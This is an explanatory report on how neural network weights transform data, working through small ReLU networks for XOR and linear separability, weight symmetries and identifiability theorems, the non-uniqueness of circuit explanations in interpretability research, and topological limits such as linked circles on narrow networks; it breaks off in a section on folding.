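# Neural network weights: how they transform data and why they are hard to explain

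## What weights, layers and representation spaces are

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and outputs other numbers, such as one score for "dog" and one for "wolf". It does this through a series of fairly simple steps called layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous list. *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a section of an online AI textbook, writes the network as nested functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), where n is the depth of the network. The last function is the output layer, and the others are hidden layers.

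Most of the adjustable constants are weights. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review for *Nature*, compare them to knobs that define what the machine does with its input. A typical system of that time had hundreds of millions of weights, and the largest language models now have hundreds of billions or more. People often say that the weights move the data into a new space where a flat boundary can divide the classes, and that nobody can say what the individual weights are doing. Most of the terms in the first claim have exact meanings, which can be shown with a network small enough to work through on paper.

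### One layer, step by step

The basic unit is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called its bias. It passes the total through a fixed function, the nonlinearity, and the result is the neuron's activation. A common nonlinearity is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

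A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same inputs. Put each neuron's weights into one row of a matrix W, and its bias into one entry of a vector b, and the whole layer becomes

h = f(Wx + b)

where x is the list of inputs, h is the list of activations, and f is the nonlinearity, which acts on each entry separately. A layer with n inputs and m neurons has m × n weights and m biases.

Weights and activations are both numbers inside the network. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations change from one input to another, such as between two photographs. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) explains that this is useful because the same weights act on different inputs, so if the activations for "Tuesday" and "Thursday" are nearly the same, the two words will have nearly the same effects later in the network.

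A pair of inputs is a point in a plane, so we can draw what a two-neuron layer does to it. *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), an essay by Chris Olah, breaks such a layer into a multiplication by W, a shift by b, and the nonlinearity. As an example, we can send three points through a layer where W has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), b is (−3, 1), and the nonlinearity is ReLU.

| Point | Input x | After the matrix, Wx | After the bias, Wx + b | After ReLU, h |
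|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| B | (2, 1) | (3, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| C | (3, 1) | (4, −2) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |

For point A, the first neuron computes 1×1 + 1×1 = 2, and the second computes −1×1 + 1×1 = 0. Geometrically, this matrix rotates the whole plane 45 degrees clockwise about the origin and stretches it by √2, or about 1.41, so the level row of three points becomes a sloping one. Adding the bias moves every point 3 to the left and 1 up, which puts B on the origin. ReLU then sets the negative coordinates of A and C to zero. This moves each of them onto an axis and bends the straight row into a right angle with B at the corner.

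A matrix with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) flattens the plane onto a single line. It sends both (1, 2) and (2, 1) to (3, 6), and no later layer can separate them. W does not have to be square. With 784 inputs and 100 neurons, it maps points from a 784-dimensional space to a 100-dimensional one.

ReLU also moves a larger share of the space as layers widen. *Neural Networks as Distribution Transformers*, a draft textbook chapter by Torralba, Isola and Freeman, points out that in a layer of N neurons, only 1/2ᴺ of the space has all its coordinates positive. That part is a quarter of the space with two neurons and 1/1,024 with ten. ReLU leaves it in place and moves the rest.

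The "new space" in the popular description is a new set of coordinates for the same input. Input A has coordinates (1, 1) before the layer and (0, 1) after it, and the second pair is the activations of the layer's two neurons. Each layer has its own space of this kind, called its representation space, with one dimension per neuron, so a layer of 4,000 neurons gives every input 4,000 coordinates.

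### Flat boundaries, and why the bend matters

The last step of a classifier is normally a linear readout. It scores each class by a weighted sum of the final activations plus a constant, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. With two classes, this is equivalent to checking whether a single weighted sum is above a threshold. The points where the sum equals the threshold form a hyperplane, which is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space. In two dimensions it is a line, and in three it is a plane. Two classes are linearly separable if some hyperplane has all of one class on one side and all of the other class on the other side.

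Suppose that A and C belong to one class and B to another. No line can separate the classes in the original coordinates, because B lies exactly halfway between A and C. Any weighted sum at B is the average of the sums at A and C, so if those two are above the threshold, B is too. After the layer, h₁ + h₂ equals 1 for A and C and 0 for B, so the line h₁ + h₂ = ½ separates the classes.

In the coordinates of the original plane, that same boundary line has three straight pieces. It climbs to a height of 1.25, runs level over the top of B, and comes down again between B and C. *neural network pictures*, a course page from Dartmouth's mathematics department, describes the general case, in which a flat boundary between activations corresponds to a curved one between inputs.

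LeCun and colleagues use dogs to illustrate why real tasks need layers between the input and a linear classifier. Two photographs of Samoyeds, a white and rather wolf-like breed, can differ in almost every pixel if the dogs are in different poses and settings. A Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose on the same snow can have very similar pixels. A linear classifier on raw pixels can only divide the space in two with a hyperplane, and no hyperplane will reliably put both Samoyeds on one side and the wolf on the other. The layers in between have to transform the pixels into coordinates that depend much more on breed than on pose.

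In the small example the matrix and the bias could not have done the job alone. Before ReLU acts, the three points are at (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, −1), still in a row with B in the middle. Any further matrix or shift would keep B in the middle. The algebra behind this, which the course page *Neural Networks* sets out, takes one line. Feed the output of one layer without a nonlinearity into another, and the result is

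W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

The right-hand side is a single layer with matrix W₂W₁ and bias W₂b₁ + b₂. A stack of a hundred such layers can represent only what one layer can.

### How training sets the weights

A person chose each of the six numbers in the example for a purpose. In networks of useful size, gradient descent sets the weights, usually starting from random values. The network scores a small batch of examples with known answers, and an objective function measures the error E. Backpropagation then uses the chain rule from calculus to compute, for each weight w, the rate ∂E/∂w at which the error would change if w increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that should lower the error, from w to w − η·∂E/∂w, where η controls the step size. The procedure repeats with new batches until the average error stops falling.

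People choose the data, the number and size of the layers, and the measure of error, but not what each neuron will stand for. A weight ends up at 0.37 through many small corrections, and training never checks whether the neuron it feeds corresponds to anything a person has a word for. The order of the neurons is also arbitrary. Swapping two of them, along with all the weights leading in and out, does not change the function the network computes. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the company's engineers design the rules for training language models but not the behaviours that emerge.

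### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which combine layers like those described above with attention layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers using only a few terms.

- A token is a word or a piece of a word, and an embedding matrix gives each token in the vocabulary its own starting vector.
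- The residual stream is the running total at each position in the text: the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added to it.
- Attention carries information from the residual stream of one token to that of another.
- An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time: it applies a layer h = f(Wx + b), then a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream.
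- The unembedding is a last matrix that turns the stream into one score for each token that might come next.

The unembedding is a linear readout with the whole vocabulary as its classes, so the description in terms of flat boundaries also applies to text. Attention fits the layer formula less well. For each text, an attention layer computes how much each position should take from each of the others by comparing vectors computed at those positions. Many writers call these proportions "attention weights", but they change with the input, so this report calls them activations and reserves "weights" for the fixed matrices used to compute them.

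### Three claims in one

With these terms it is possible to take the popular description apart. It contains three claims, and they need quite different kinds of support.

It follows from the formula that the layers of every network transform data, even when the weights are still random and the answers are useless. We can therefore infer very little from this alone about what training has achieved.

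The claim that the classes end up linearly separable is much stronger, and writers state it with varying confidence. *Feedforward Deep Networks*, a chapter in a 2015 draft of the textbook *Deep Learning*, says only that a problem "can become separable" after a nonlinear transformation maps the data into a new space. LeCun and colleagues write that the hidden layers can be seen as distorting the input until the categories are linearly separable by the last layer. *Origami in N dimensions* (2022) says that the last hidden layer of a trained classifier must make the classes linearly separable, because the output layer is a linear readout.

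The requirement is sound, but it applies only to the extent that the network classifies correctly. If a network mislabels 3% of its training images, its readout has not separated the classes, and a network that makes no mistakes in training may still make them on new images. This is easy to miss in the usual teaching pictures, which show cases that work. In *Problem Motivation, Linear Algebra, and Visualization*, a set of New York University course notes, a network stretches the plane until the five coloured arms of a spiral are completely separated. We have to measure how much separation a real network achieves, and in which layer, but we can sometimes prove whether a network of a given shape could achieve it at all.

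The last claim is that the weights cannot be read. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that this was the conventional wisdom for decades and that people regarded the models as inscrutable "black boxes". Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as reading, because a person can know what a network does in at least three senses.

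One is access to the numbers, which in the example above are four weights, two biases and the readout. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has the same access to many more numbers, and in this sense nothing is hidden.

Another is being able to predict the output. For the new point (2.2, 1), the small network's activations are (0.2, 0). The sum is below ½, so the network assigns the point to B's class. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can predict the output of a network of any size by running it. People can also predict outputs without seeing the weights. Someone who has used a good image classifier for a week can guess how it will label a clear photograph of a dog.

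Explaining the computation requires more than either. Along the row where A, B and C lie, the first neuron measures how far a point is to the right of 2, and the second measures how far it is to the left of 2. The readout adds the two to get the distance from B, and the network assigns every point less than half a unit away to B's class. This account explains the role of every number in the network and predicts the effect of changing one. If the first bias is changed from −3 to −4, the first neuron stays at zero until a point passes 3, so C should fall into B's class, and it does.

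Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the memory that the program works on. The program file is a complete and finite description of what the program does, but someone who has it may still understand none of it. To understand an instruction such as y = x + 5, one has to know what x and y represent. Olah argues that the same is true of a weight, because it only describes how one activation affects another, and one has to understand both. The −1 in the example can be read as "further right counts against" because its input is a horizontal position and the neuron it feeds measures distance to the left. In a large trained network, neither activation is labelled. Trying out inputs cannot supply the missing meanings, because the number of possible inputs grows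 exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Explanation in this sense is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer what networks compute. OpenAI describes the field's goal as a complete account of a model's computations. Its researchers fully explained a few simple behaviours in small models they had trained to be easier to read. For more complicated behaviours they found only partial explanations, which still predicted what the models would do. Large parts of the computation in those models remained unexplained.

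## A two-neuron network for exclusive-or, worked by hand

Exclusive-or, or XOR, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No linear classifier can compute it, but a network with two ReLU neurons can. This network has nine adjustable numbers: four weights and two biases in the layer, and two weights and a constant in the readout. It is small enough to show, with exact examples, why a network's weights cannot be worked out from its answers and why more than one explanation can fit the same weights.

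### Why no line separates the classes

The four inputs are the corners of a square. The two inputs in class 1, (1, 0) and (0, 1), sit at opposite corners, and so do the two in class 0, (0, 0) and (1, 1). A linear classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and outputs 1 when the result is above zero. To classify all four inputs correctly, it must satisfy four inequalities.

| Input | Correct answer | Requirement |
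|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle requirements gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the top and bottom ones gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. Both can't be true, so no choice of w₁, w₂ and b works. Using a classifier that answers 1 below zero leads to the same contradiction with the signs reversed. Of the 16 ways to label the four corners, only exclusive-or and its reverse have this problem.

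Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train a network with hidden neurons to compute exclusive-or.

### A network that counts

One solution uses these two neurons and this readout:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

The network answers 1 when the output is above ½.

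| Input | x₁ + x₂ | Activations (h₁, h₂) | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The first neuron counts how many inputs are on. The second stays at zero unless both inputs are on, in which case the readout subtracts 2 to cancel the first neuron's count.

With h₁ on the horizontal axis and h₂ on the vertical one, the boundary is the line h₁ − 2h₂ = ½. It crosses the horizontal axis at ½ and rises one unit for every two units to the right. Its height at h₁ = 1 is ¼, so the point (1, 0) lies below it. The points (0, 0) and (2, 1) lie above it, because its height is −¼ at h₁ = 0 and ¾ at h₁ = 2.

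Both neurons receive the same sum, so the weight matrix first maps the whole square onto a single line, with (0, 0) at one end, (1, 1) at the other, and the two class-1 inputs at the same point in the middle. Points A, B and C started out in the same arrangement, and the same remedy works here. The second neuron starts to respond exactly at the middle of the line, which bends the line there.

In the input plane, the output rises from 0 to 1 as x₁ + x₂ goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as the sum goes from 1 to 2. The output equals ½ along two parallel lines, x₁ + x₂ = ½ and x₁ + x₂ = 1½, so the single line that separates the activations corresponds to two lines that separate the inputs. The network assigns every input between these lines to class 1.

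### A network that compares

A different pair of neurons gives the same four answers:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

output = h₁ + h₂

One neuron's output, h₁, is the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, and the other's, h₂, is the amount by which x₂ exceeds x₁. At most one output is above zero, and their sum is the absolute difference between x₁ and x₂. The layer leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged and sends both (0, 0) and (1, 1) to the origin. The line h₁ + h₂ = ½ separates the classes.

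The counting network maps the two input pairs of class 1 to the same hidden point and keeps those of class 0 two units apart in h₁, while the comparing network merges class 0 and keeps class 1 apart. Only the counting network has a neuron that detects when both inputs are on, and the four answers can't reveal this difference because they are the same for both networks.

The counting network and the comparing network agree on all four exclusive-or inputs but differ at some other points in the plane. At (½, ½), for example, the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0. Saying that two networks "behave the same" can mean that they agree on some list of inputs or that they compute the same function everywhere, and the two meanings have very different consequences for the weights.

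### Changes that no test of the output can detect

We can adjust the weights of the counting network in several ways without changing its output at any point of the plane.

The simplest way to change the weights without changing the network's output is to reorder the neurons within a layer, along with their weights. A layer of 100 neurons has 100! orders, or about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷, and a second layer of 100 multiplies the total by the same number again. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as perhaps the most studied redundancy in network weights. It matters when engineers merge two separately trained networks by averaging their weights. Neuron 17 in one network may do the same job as neuron 64 in the other, so the engineers first have to find an order in which the neurons match.

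A ReLU neuron's weights can also be rescaled without changing the network's output. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) equals c × ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by c is canceled by dividing its output weights by c. With c = 10, the second neuron of the counting network becomes ReLU(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10), and its readout weight goes from −2 to −0.2. Ranking the weights by size would now put this neuron's input weights first and its readout weight last. The product of an input weight and the readout weight stays the same, since 10 × −0.2 is still −2. A negative c does not work, because ReLU(−z) is zero wherever ReLU(z) is positive.

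Each neuron can be scaled separately using any positive value of c, so for every ReLU network without dead neurons, there are infinitely many others with different weights that compute exactly the same function.

Rotation is possible only in parts of a network where nothing acts on the coordinates one by one. Suppose that one matrix A writes into a space and a later matrix B reads from it, with no nonlinearity in between, so that the overall effect is BA. Take any rotation R, replace A with RA, and replace B with BR⁻¹, where R⁻¹ is the rotation in the opposite direction. Then

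(BR⁻¹)(RA) = BA.

If A writes the number 3 into the first of two coordinates and B reads that coordinate with weight 1, then after a 45-degree rotation A writes about 2.12 into each coordinate and B reads each with weight about 0.71. The result is still 3, but each side now has two nonzero weights instead of one, and coordinate 1 no longer stands for what it did before. Any other invertible matrix would work in place of R, although only rotations and reflections also preserve all lengths and angles.

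A transformer's residual stream is almost a space of this kind, because attention and MLP layers read from it and write to it through matrices. But the normalisation steps in most real models restrict which rotations leave the function exactly unchanged.

Most rotations change the result of a ReLU layer, even if we undo them afterwards. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) a quarter turn anticlockwise, we get (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The result depends on the choice of axes because ReLU acts on each neuron's value separately, and this is one reason why people look for meaning in single neurons.

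### When the function does fix the weights

Suppose someone can query a ReLU network at every point but cannot look inside it. The graph of its output consists of flat pieces joined along creases, and each crease lies where a neuron switches on or off. The counting network has creases along x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1. The position of each crease gives one neuron's incoming weights and bias, up to a common factor.

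The readout weights equal the changes in the output's slope as x₁ + x₂ increases. The slope goes from 0 to 1 at the first crease, a change of +1, and from 1 to −1 at the second, a change of −2. A neuron that switches off at a crease changes the slope by the same amount as one that switches on, so these changes don't determine each neuron's direction. But reversing either neuron, or both, would give the output a nonzero slope where x₁ + x₂ is negative, and the output is flat there. Any two-neuron ReLU network that matches the counting network on the entire plane therefore has the same weights, up to order and scale.

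Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, proved a result of this kind for deep networks. It covers architectures with a single output in which no layer is wider than the one before it and every hidden layer has at least two neurons. For each such architecture, they constructed a network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and scaling, provided the networks compared with it are not degenerate in certain ways. Almost all networks meet that condition. However, the theorem guarantees only one such network per architecture, and does not show that every trained network has this property. It also does not apply to the counting network, whose two neurons have identical incoming weights, so we need to work through that case by hand.

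In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) used the creases to build an algorithm that recovers a network's weights. The algorithm queries the network along long straight lines through the input space to find points where the slope changes. It fits a flat boundary around each point, then checks whether the boundary is still straight far away. Boundaries from first-layer neurons stay straight, while those from later layers bend where they cross the boundaries of earlier neurons. The algorithm calculates the weight between the two neurons from the amount of bending.

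They tried the algorithm on random networks, on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and on networks that had memorised 1,000 random points. It recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, with very small errors. The number of queries needed to recover the first layer grew in proportion to its number of neurons. In the second layer, the algorithm sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights.

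Some of those weights were impossible to recover. If one neuron is always off whenever a neuron in the next layer is on, slightly changing the weight between them has no effect on any output. Rolnick and Körding point out that networks with such weights are not vanishingly rare.

Later work covers more architectures. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023) deals with networks in which every layer is at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar proved the broadest result so far in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026). If the input and all hidden layers have width two or more, there is an open set of weights (a region with nonzero volume) in which the function determines the weights up to order and scale.

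The number of independent ways to vary the function is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron's weights can be rescaled without changing the function. For the exclusive-or architecture, this is 9 − 2 = 7. Grillo and Montúfar also constructed networks whose weights can vary in other ways without changing the function, even though no neuron can be removed, so an efficient network does not necessarily have unique weights.

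All these theorems assume that the output is known throughout a region of the input space, and the choice of region matters. Changing the counting network's first neuron to ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 5) and subtracting 5 in the readout leaves the output the same for all inputs between 0 and 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative there, so the old and new ReLUs both pass their inputs through unchanged. The new weights are not a reordered or rescaled version of the old ones, yet the outputs differ only where x₁ + x₂ is negative, which never happens with exclusive-or inputs. People normally know a trained network's behaviour only on a finite set of inputs, which constrains its weights much less than any of the theorems require.

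### How many explanations fit one network

Interpretability researchers usually know a network's weights, but they can still disagree about what the network is doing. A four-neuron network that combines the counting and comparing networks shows how this can happen. Its output is h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄, where h₃ and h₄ are the comparing pair. On the four inputs the output is 0, 2, 2 and 0, so a threshold of ½ still gives exclusive-or.

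A common way to find the circuit for a behaviour is to remove parts of the network and see whether the rest still behaves correctly. Here, the comparing pair and the counting pair each get every answer right when we remove the other. There are 15 ways to keep at least one of the four neurons, and six of them reproduce all four answers. Four of those six are a working pair plus one or two spare neurons. The other two are the pairs alone, which have no neuron in common and use different methods.

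A single circuit can also be interpreted in several ways. If we treat activations above zero in the counting network as true and the rest as false, the first neuron computes "x₁ or x₂" and the second computes "x₁ and x₂". The readout could then be computing either "the first and not the second" or "exactly one of the two". These rules differ only when the first neuron is false and the second is true, which never happens in normal operation.

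We can settle this by running the network on (1, 1) while overwriting h₁ with 0, its value on input (0, 0). The readout then receives 0 and 1 and outputs −2, which is below the threshold. The reading "exactly one of the two" is wrong because it predicts the answer 1 here. Researchers call this an interchange intervention because it exchanges an activation from one run for the corresponding activation from another.

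In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how far such ambiguity goes. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. They trained multilayer perceptrons on logic functions, keeping the networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation.

They tested two strategies that cover most work in the field. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's answers and then work out what its parts mean. The second is to start with an algorithm and search for parts of the network whose activations behave like the algorithm's intermediate steps, using interchange interventions as the test.

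Both strategies gave more than one result. In a network trained on exclusive-or, 85 circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, giving about 45,500 pairs of a circuit and an interpretation. The strategy that starts from algorithms produced 159 mappings between algorithms and parts of the network. A network trained on images of handwritten digits also had more than one valid circuit.

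The total of 45,500 depends on what counts as a different explanation, and some of the explanations may differ only in trivial ways, like the spare neurons above. Not all the differences are trivial, though. *how far can observation take us*, a LessWrong forum post, describes a replication on an exclusive-or network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. It found several circuits with perfect accuracy, and in many cases neither of two circuits contained the other. Different circuits tied for the fewest connections, so choosing the smallest did not single one out either. The post then compares the two best candidates on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10), and finds no clear winner.

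### Does it matter that explanations are not unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict the network's behavior and change it as they intend, and several explanations can meet that standard. This seems right for some purposes, but an engineer who wants to switch off exclusive-or in the four-neuron network needs to know that it has two working pairs. If the engineer has found only the counting pair and removes it, the network's answers will not change.

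Others argue that the criteria are too loose. Both the strategy that starts from algorithms and much other work rest on causal abstraction, a theory in which an algorithm explains a network if we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's states so that interventions on one have the effects predicted by the other. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In their experiments, language models with random weights could not work out which person in a sentence was the indirect object, yet with sufficiently powerful translations they passed every interchange test for an algorithm that does this, because the translation supplied the computation that the tests attributed to the network.

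Sutter and colleagues say that restricting the translation, for example to linear functions, avoids this collapse. But the linear restriction assumes that the network stores information linearly, so the choice of translation needs its own justification. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, suggest judging translations by how well the resulting explanations generalise and predict. Their worked example contains two copies of the comparing pair and treats each pair as one variable, "these two inputs match", which is true when the two neurons have equal activations. This translation is hard to object to. Anyone can check it by hand, and it is far simpler than the translations in the random language models.

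Another response is that circuits with different connections may amount to one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a token from earlier in the text, but the tokens ranged from rare to common. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, yet each circuit also worked on the other kinds of token. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. They conclude that the algorithm that searches for circuits picks one of many interchangeable ones, partly by chance.

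This will not solve the problem in general. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from the same premise as Méloux and colleagues, and found by measurement that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The four-neuron network shows how both results are possible. Adding a spare neuron to the counting pair does not change its mechanism, but the comparing pair uses a different mechanism and gives a different answer at (½, ½).

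In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found a direct way to measure how often this happens in language models. He gave three small models questions that take two steps, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This often made the model give the intermediate answer, "France", while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did. A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so he could test them all.

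In 28 cases, counting each model and question separately, overwriting the whole group made the model prefer the intermediate answer. The full group was rarely necessary, and in some cases a single neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do it alone. This was true in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its original answer, but only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. In the other nine confident cases, any two subsets that changed the answer shared at least one neuron. Yavuz calls the comparison by confidence exploratory, because he chose the dividing line after seeing the results for one of the models.

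## Rings and linked loops: when a network can and cannot separate two classes

Two ReLU neurons were enough to separate the four points of exclusive-or. For some other pairs of classes, a network with two neurons in every layer cannot separate them, however many layers it has. The simplest example, from Olah's *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, is a disc and a ring around it, both centred on the origin of the plane. The disc contains every point less than 1/3 from the origin, and the ring every point between 2/3 and 1 from it.

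As with points A, B and C, no line separates the disc from the ring, because the centre of the disc lies halfway between two points of the ring, such as (0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0).

### Adding a dimension

Suppose we give every point a third coordinate, a height equal to x² + y², its squared distance from the centre. The flat plane becomes a bowl. The disc sits at the bottom, below a height of 1/9, and the ring lies between heights 4/9 and 1. A horizontal plane at height 1/4 separates them. Seen from above, it cuts the bowl along a circle of radius 1/2.

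The third dimension helps because it lets the disc and the ring move apart vertically without touching. Within the original plane, the disc cannot leave without passing through the ring.

Three ReLU neurons can roughly reproduce the bowl shape of x² + y², though a ReLU layer cannot compute it exactly. If their weight vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, and their biases are zero, the sum of their outputs, h₁ + h₂ + h₃, is between 0.87 and 1 times a point's distance from the centre, depending on the direction. The sum stays below 0.34 in the disc and above 0.57 in the ring, so the plane h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = ½ separates the classes. In the input plane, this boundary is a hexagon.

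In *Origami in N dimensions*, Christian Keup and Moritz Helias compare the effect of such a layer to throwing a flat sheet into the corner of a room. They trained three neurons on a similar problem, and the network correctly classified all of the inner class and 96.8% of the outer one. They argue that N + 1 neurons are enough to solve the same problem approximately in N dimensions.

### Why two neurons per layer are not enough

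A homeomorphism is a continuous transformation that sends different points to different places and has a continuous inverse. It can stretch, squeeze and bend a shape but cannot tear it or glue parts of it together. A layer with two inputs and two neurons is a homeomorphism if its weight matrix is invertible and its nonlinearity is tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. A chain of such layers is also a homeomorphism.

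After any number of these layers, the ring still surrounds the disc. If a line separated them, we could walk from the disc straight away from the line forever without meeting the ring, but the ring blocks every way out. A non-invertible matrix does not help, because it flattens the plane onto a line or a point, so some points of the disc land on points of the ring. Olah concluded that no neural network, regardless of depth, can classify this data without a layer of at least three hidden units. In his demonstration, a network with one layer of two hidden units reached 80% accuracy.

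His theorem about homeomorphisms leaves out ReLU, which has no inverse because it sends all negative numbers to zero. The later paper *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (2018) covers a broad family of nonlinearities that includes ReLU. It proves that networks no wider than their input cannot approximate any function with a bounded level set, meaning a bounded set of points where the function takes one particular value. A boundary drawn around the disc would be such a set.

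Beise and Dias Da Cruz (2020) give a more direct reason in *Topological properties of basins of attraction*. They proved that if such a network has a single output and a continuous, increasing nonlinearity, its highest and lowest values over any bounded region occur on the region's edge. The region within 0.8 of the centre contains the disc, and its edge lies within the ring itself. If every point of the ring scores above some threshold, then so does every point in the region, including the whole disc.

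### Two linked circles

Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, studied a similar obstacle in three dimensions. Their main example is a pair of interlocked circles that mathematicians call the Hopf link:

X(t) = (cos t, sin t, 0)

Y(s) = (1 + cos s, 0, sin s)

where t and s each run from 0 to 2π. X lies flat around the origin. Y stands upright and crosses the level of X twice, once at (0, 0, 0), in the middle of X, and once at (2, 0, 0), outside it. Neither circle surrounds the other, but we cannot pull them apart without cutting one.

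The linking number counts how many times one closed curve winds through another. To calculate it from a drawing, we give each curve a direction and mark every crossing between the two curves with +1 or −1, depending on which way the lower curve passes under the upper one. The linking number is half the sum of these marks. Two interlocked rings have two crossings with the same sign, so their linking number is 1 or −1. If one ring rests on top of the other, the two crossings have opposite signs and the linking number is 0.

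Gauss found a formula that needs no drawing:

link(X, Y) = (1/4π) ∮∮ (x − y) · (dx × dy) / |x − y|³

The linking number adds up a contribution from every pair of points, one on each curve. Moving the curves without letting them touch can only change this sum gradually. But the sum is always a whole number, which cannot change gradually, so it stays the same until the curves touch.

Linearly separable curves have linking number 0. If a plane separates two curves, each can shrink to a point on its own side. The curves never touch as they shrink, so their linking number stays the same, and for two separate points it is 0. To classify the two circles perfectly, a network therefore has to change their linking number from 1 to 0 before the readout.

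### What a layer does to the linking number

Ren and Lim check each operation in a network with three neurons per layer. Multiplying by an invertible matrix and adding a bias is a homeomorphism of the whole space, so it preserves the linking number, though a reflection reverses its sign.

The ReLU nonlinearity is not a homeomorphism, but it is monotonic, so it never reverses the order of two numbers. We can slide every point in a straight line from its old position x to its new position f(x), so that at time t it is at (1 − t)x + t·f(x). A point of X and a point of Y differ in at least one coordinate, and whichever is larger in that coordinate stays larger until the slide ends. For example, the values −2 and −1 are at −1 and −0.5 halfway through, and they meet at 0 only at the end.

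The curves therefore cannot touch during the slide, but they may touch at the end. If they do, two points from different classes have become identical, and no later layer can separate them. Otherwise, the linking number is unchanged. The same argument works for tanh, sigmoid and every other continuous increasing function, and a decreasing one only adds a change of sign.

The remaining matrices are not invertible, so they flatten the space along some direction. If we project the circles straight down, the point (1, 0, 1) of Y lands on the point (1, 0, 0) of X. The curves collide whichever direction we flatten. Suppose the flattened curves did not touch. We could then slide one of the original curves along the flattened direction as far as we liked without hitting the other, because any two points that met would have the same flattened image. Once it was far enough away, a plane would separate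 the two curves, so their linking number would be 0. But the linking number starts at 1 and cannot change unless the curves hit each other, so the flattened curves must touch.

The general theorem applies to two closed shapes that do not intersect, with dimensions m and n, in a space of d = m + n + 1 dimensions. If their linking number is not zero, no feedforward network of width d can make them linearly separable, at any depth, as long as its nonlinearities are continuous, monotonic and act on each coordinate separately. Two curves in three-dimensional space meet the dimension condition, and so do a point and a circle around it in the plane. The disc and ring contain such a pair, so the theorem covers them too. It holds for every choice of weights, so better training would not help. Yang (2025), in *Dimensionality reduction and width of deep neural networks*, had already proved a similar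 result for ReLU and several other common nonlinearities.

### How folding gets around the theorem

The absolute value does reverse the order of some numbers. Under the same slide, −1 passes 0.5 on its way to 1. Ren and Lim call this folding because the absolute value lays the negative half of an axis over the positive half, whereas ReLU squashes the negative half to zero.

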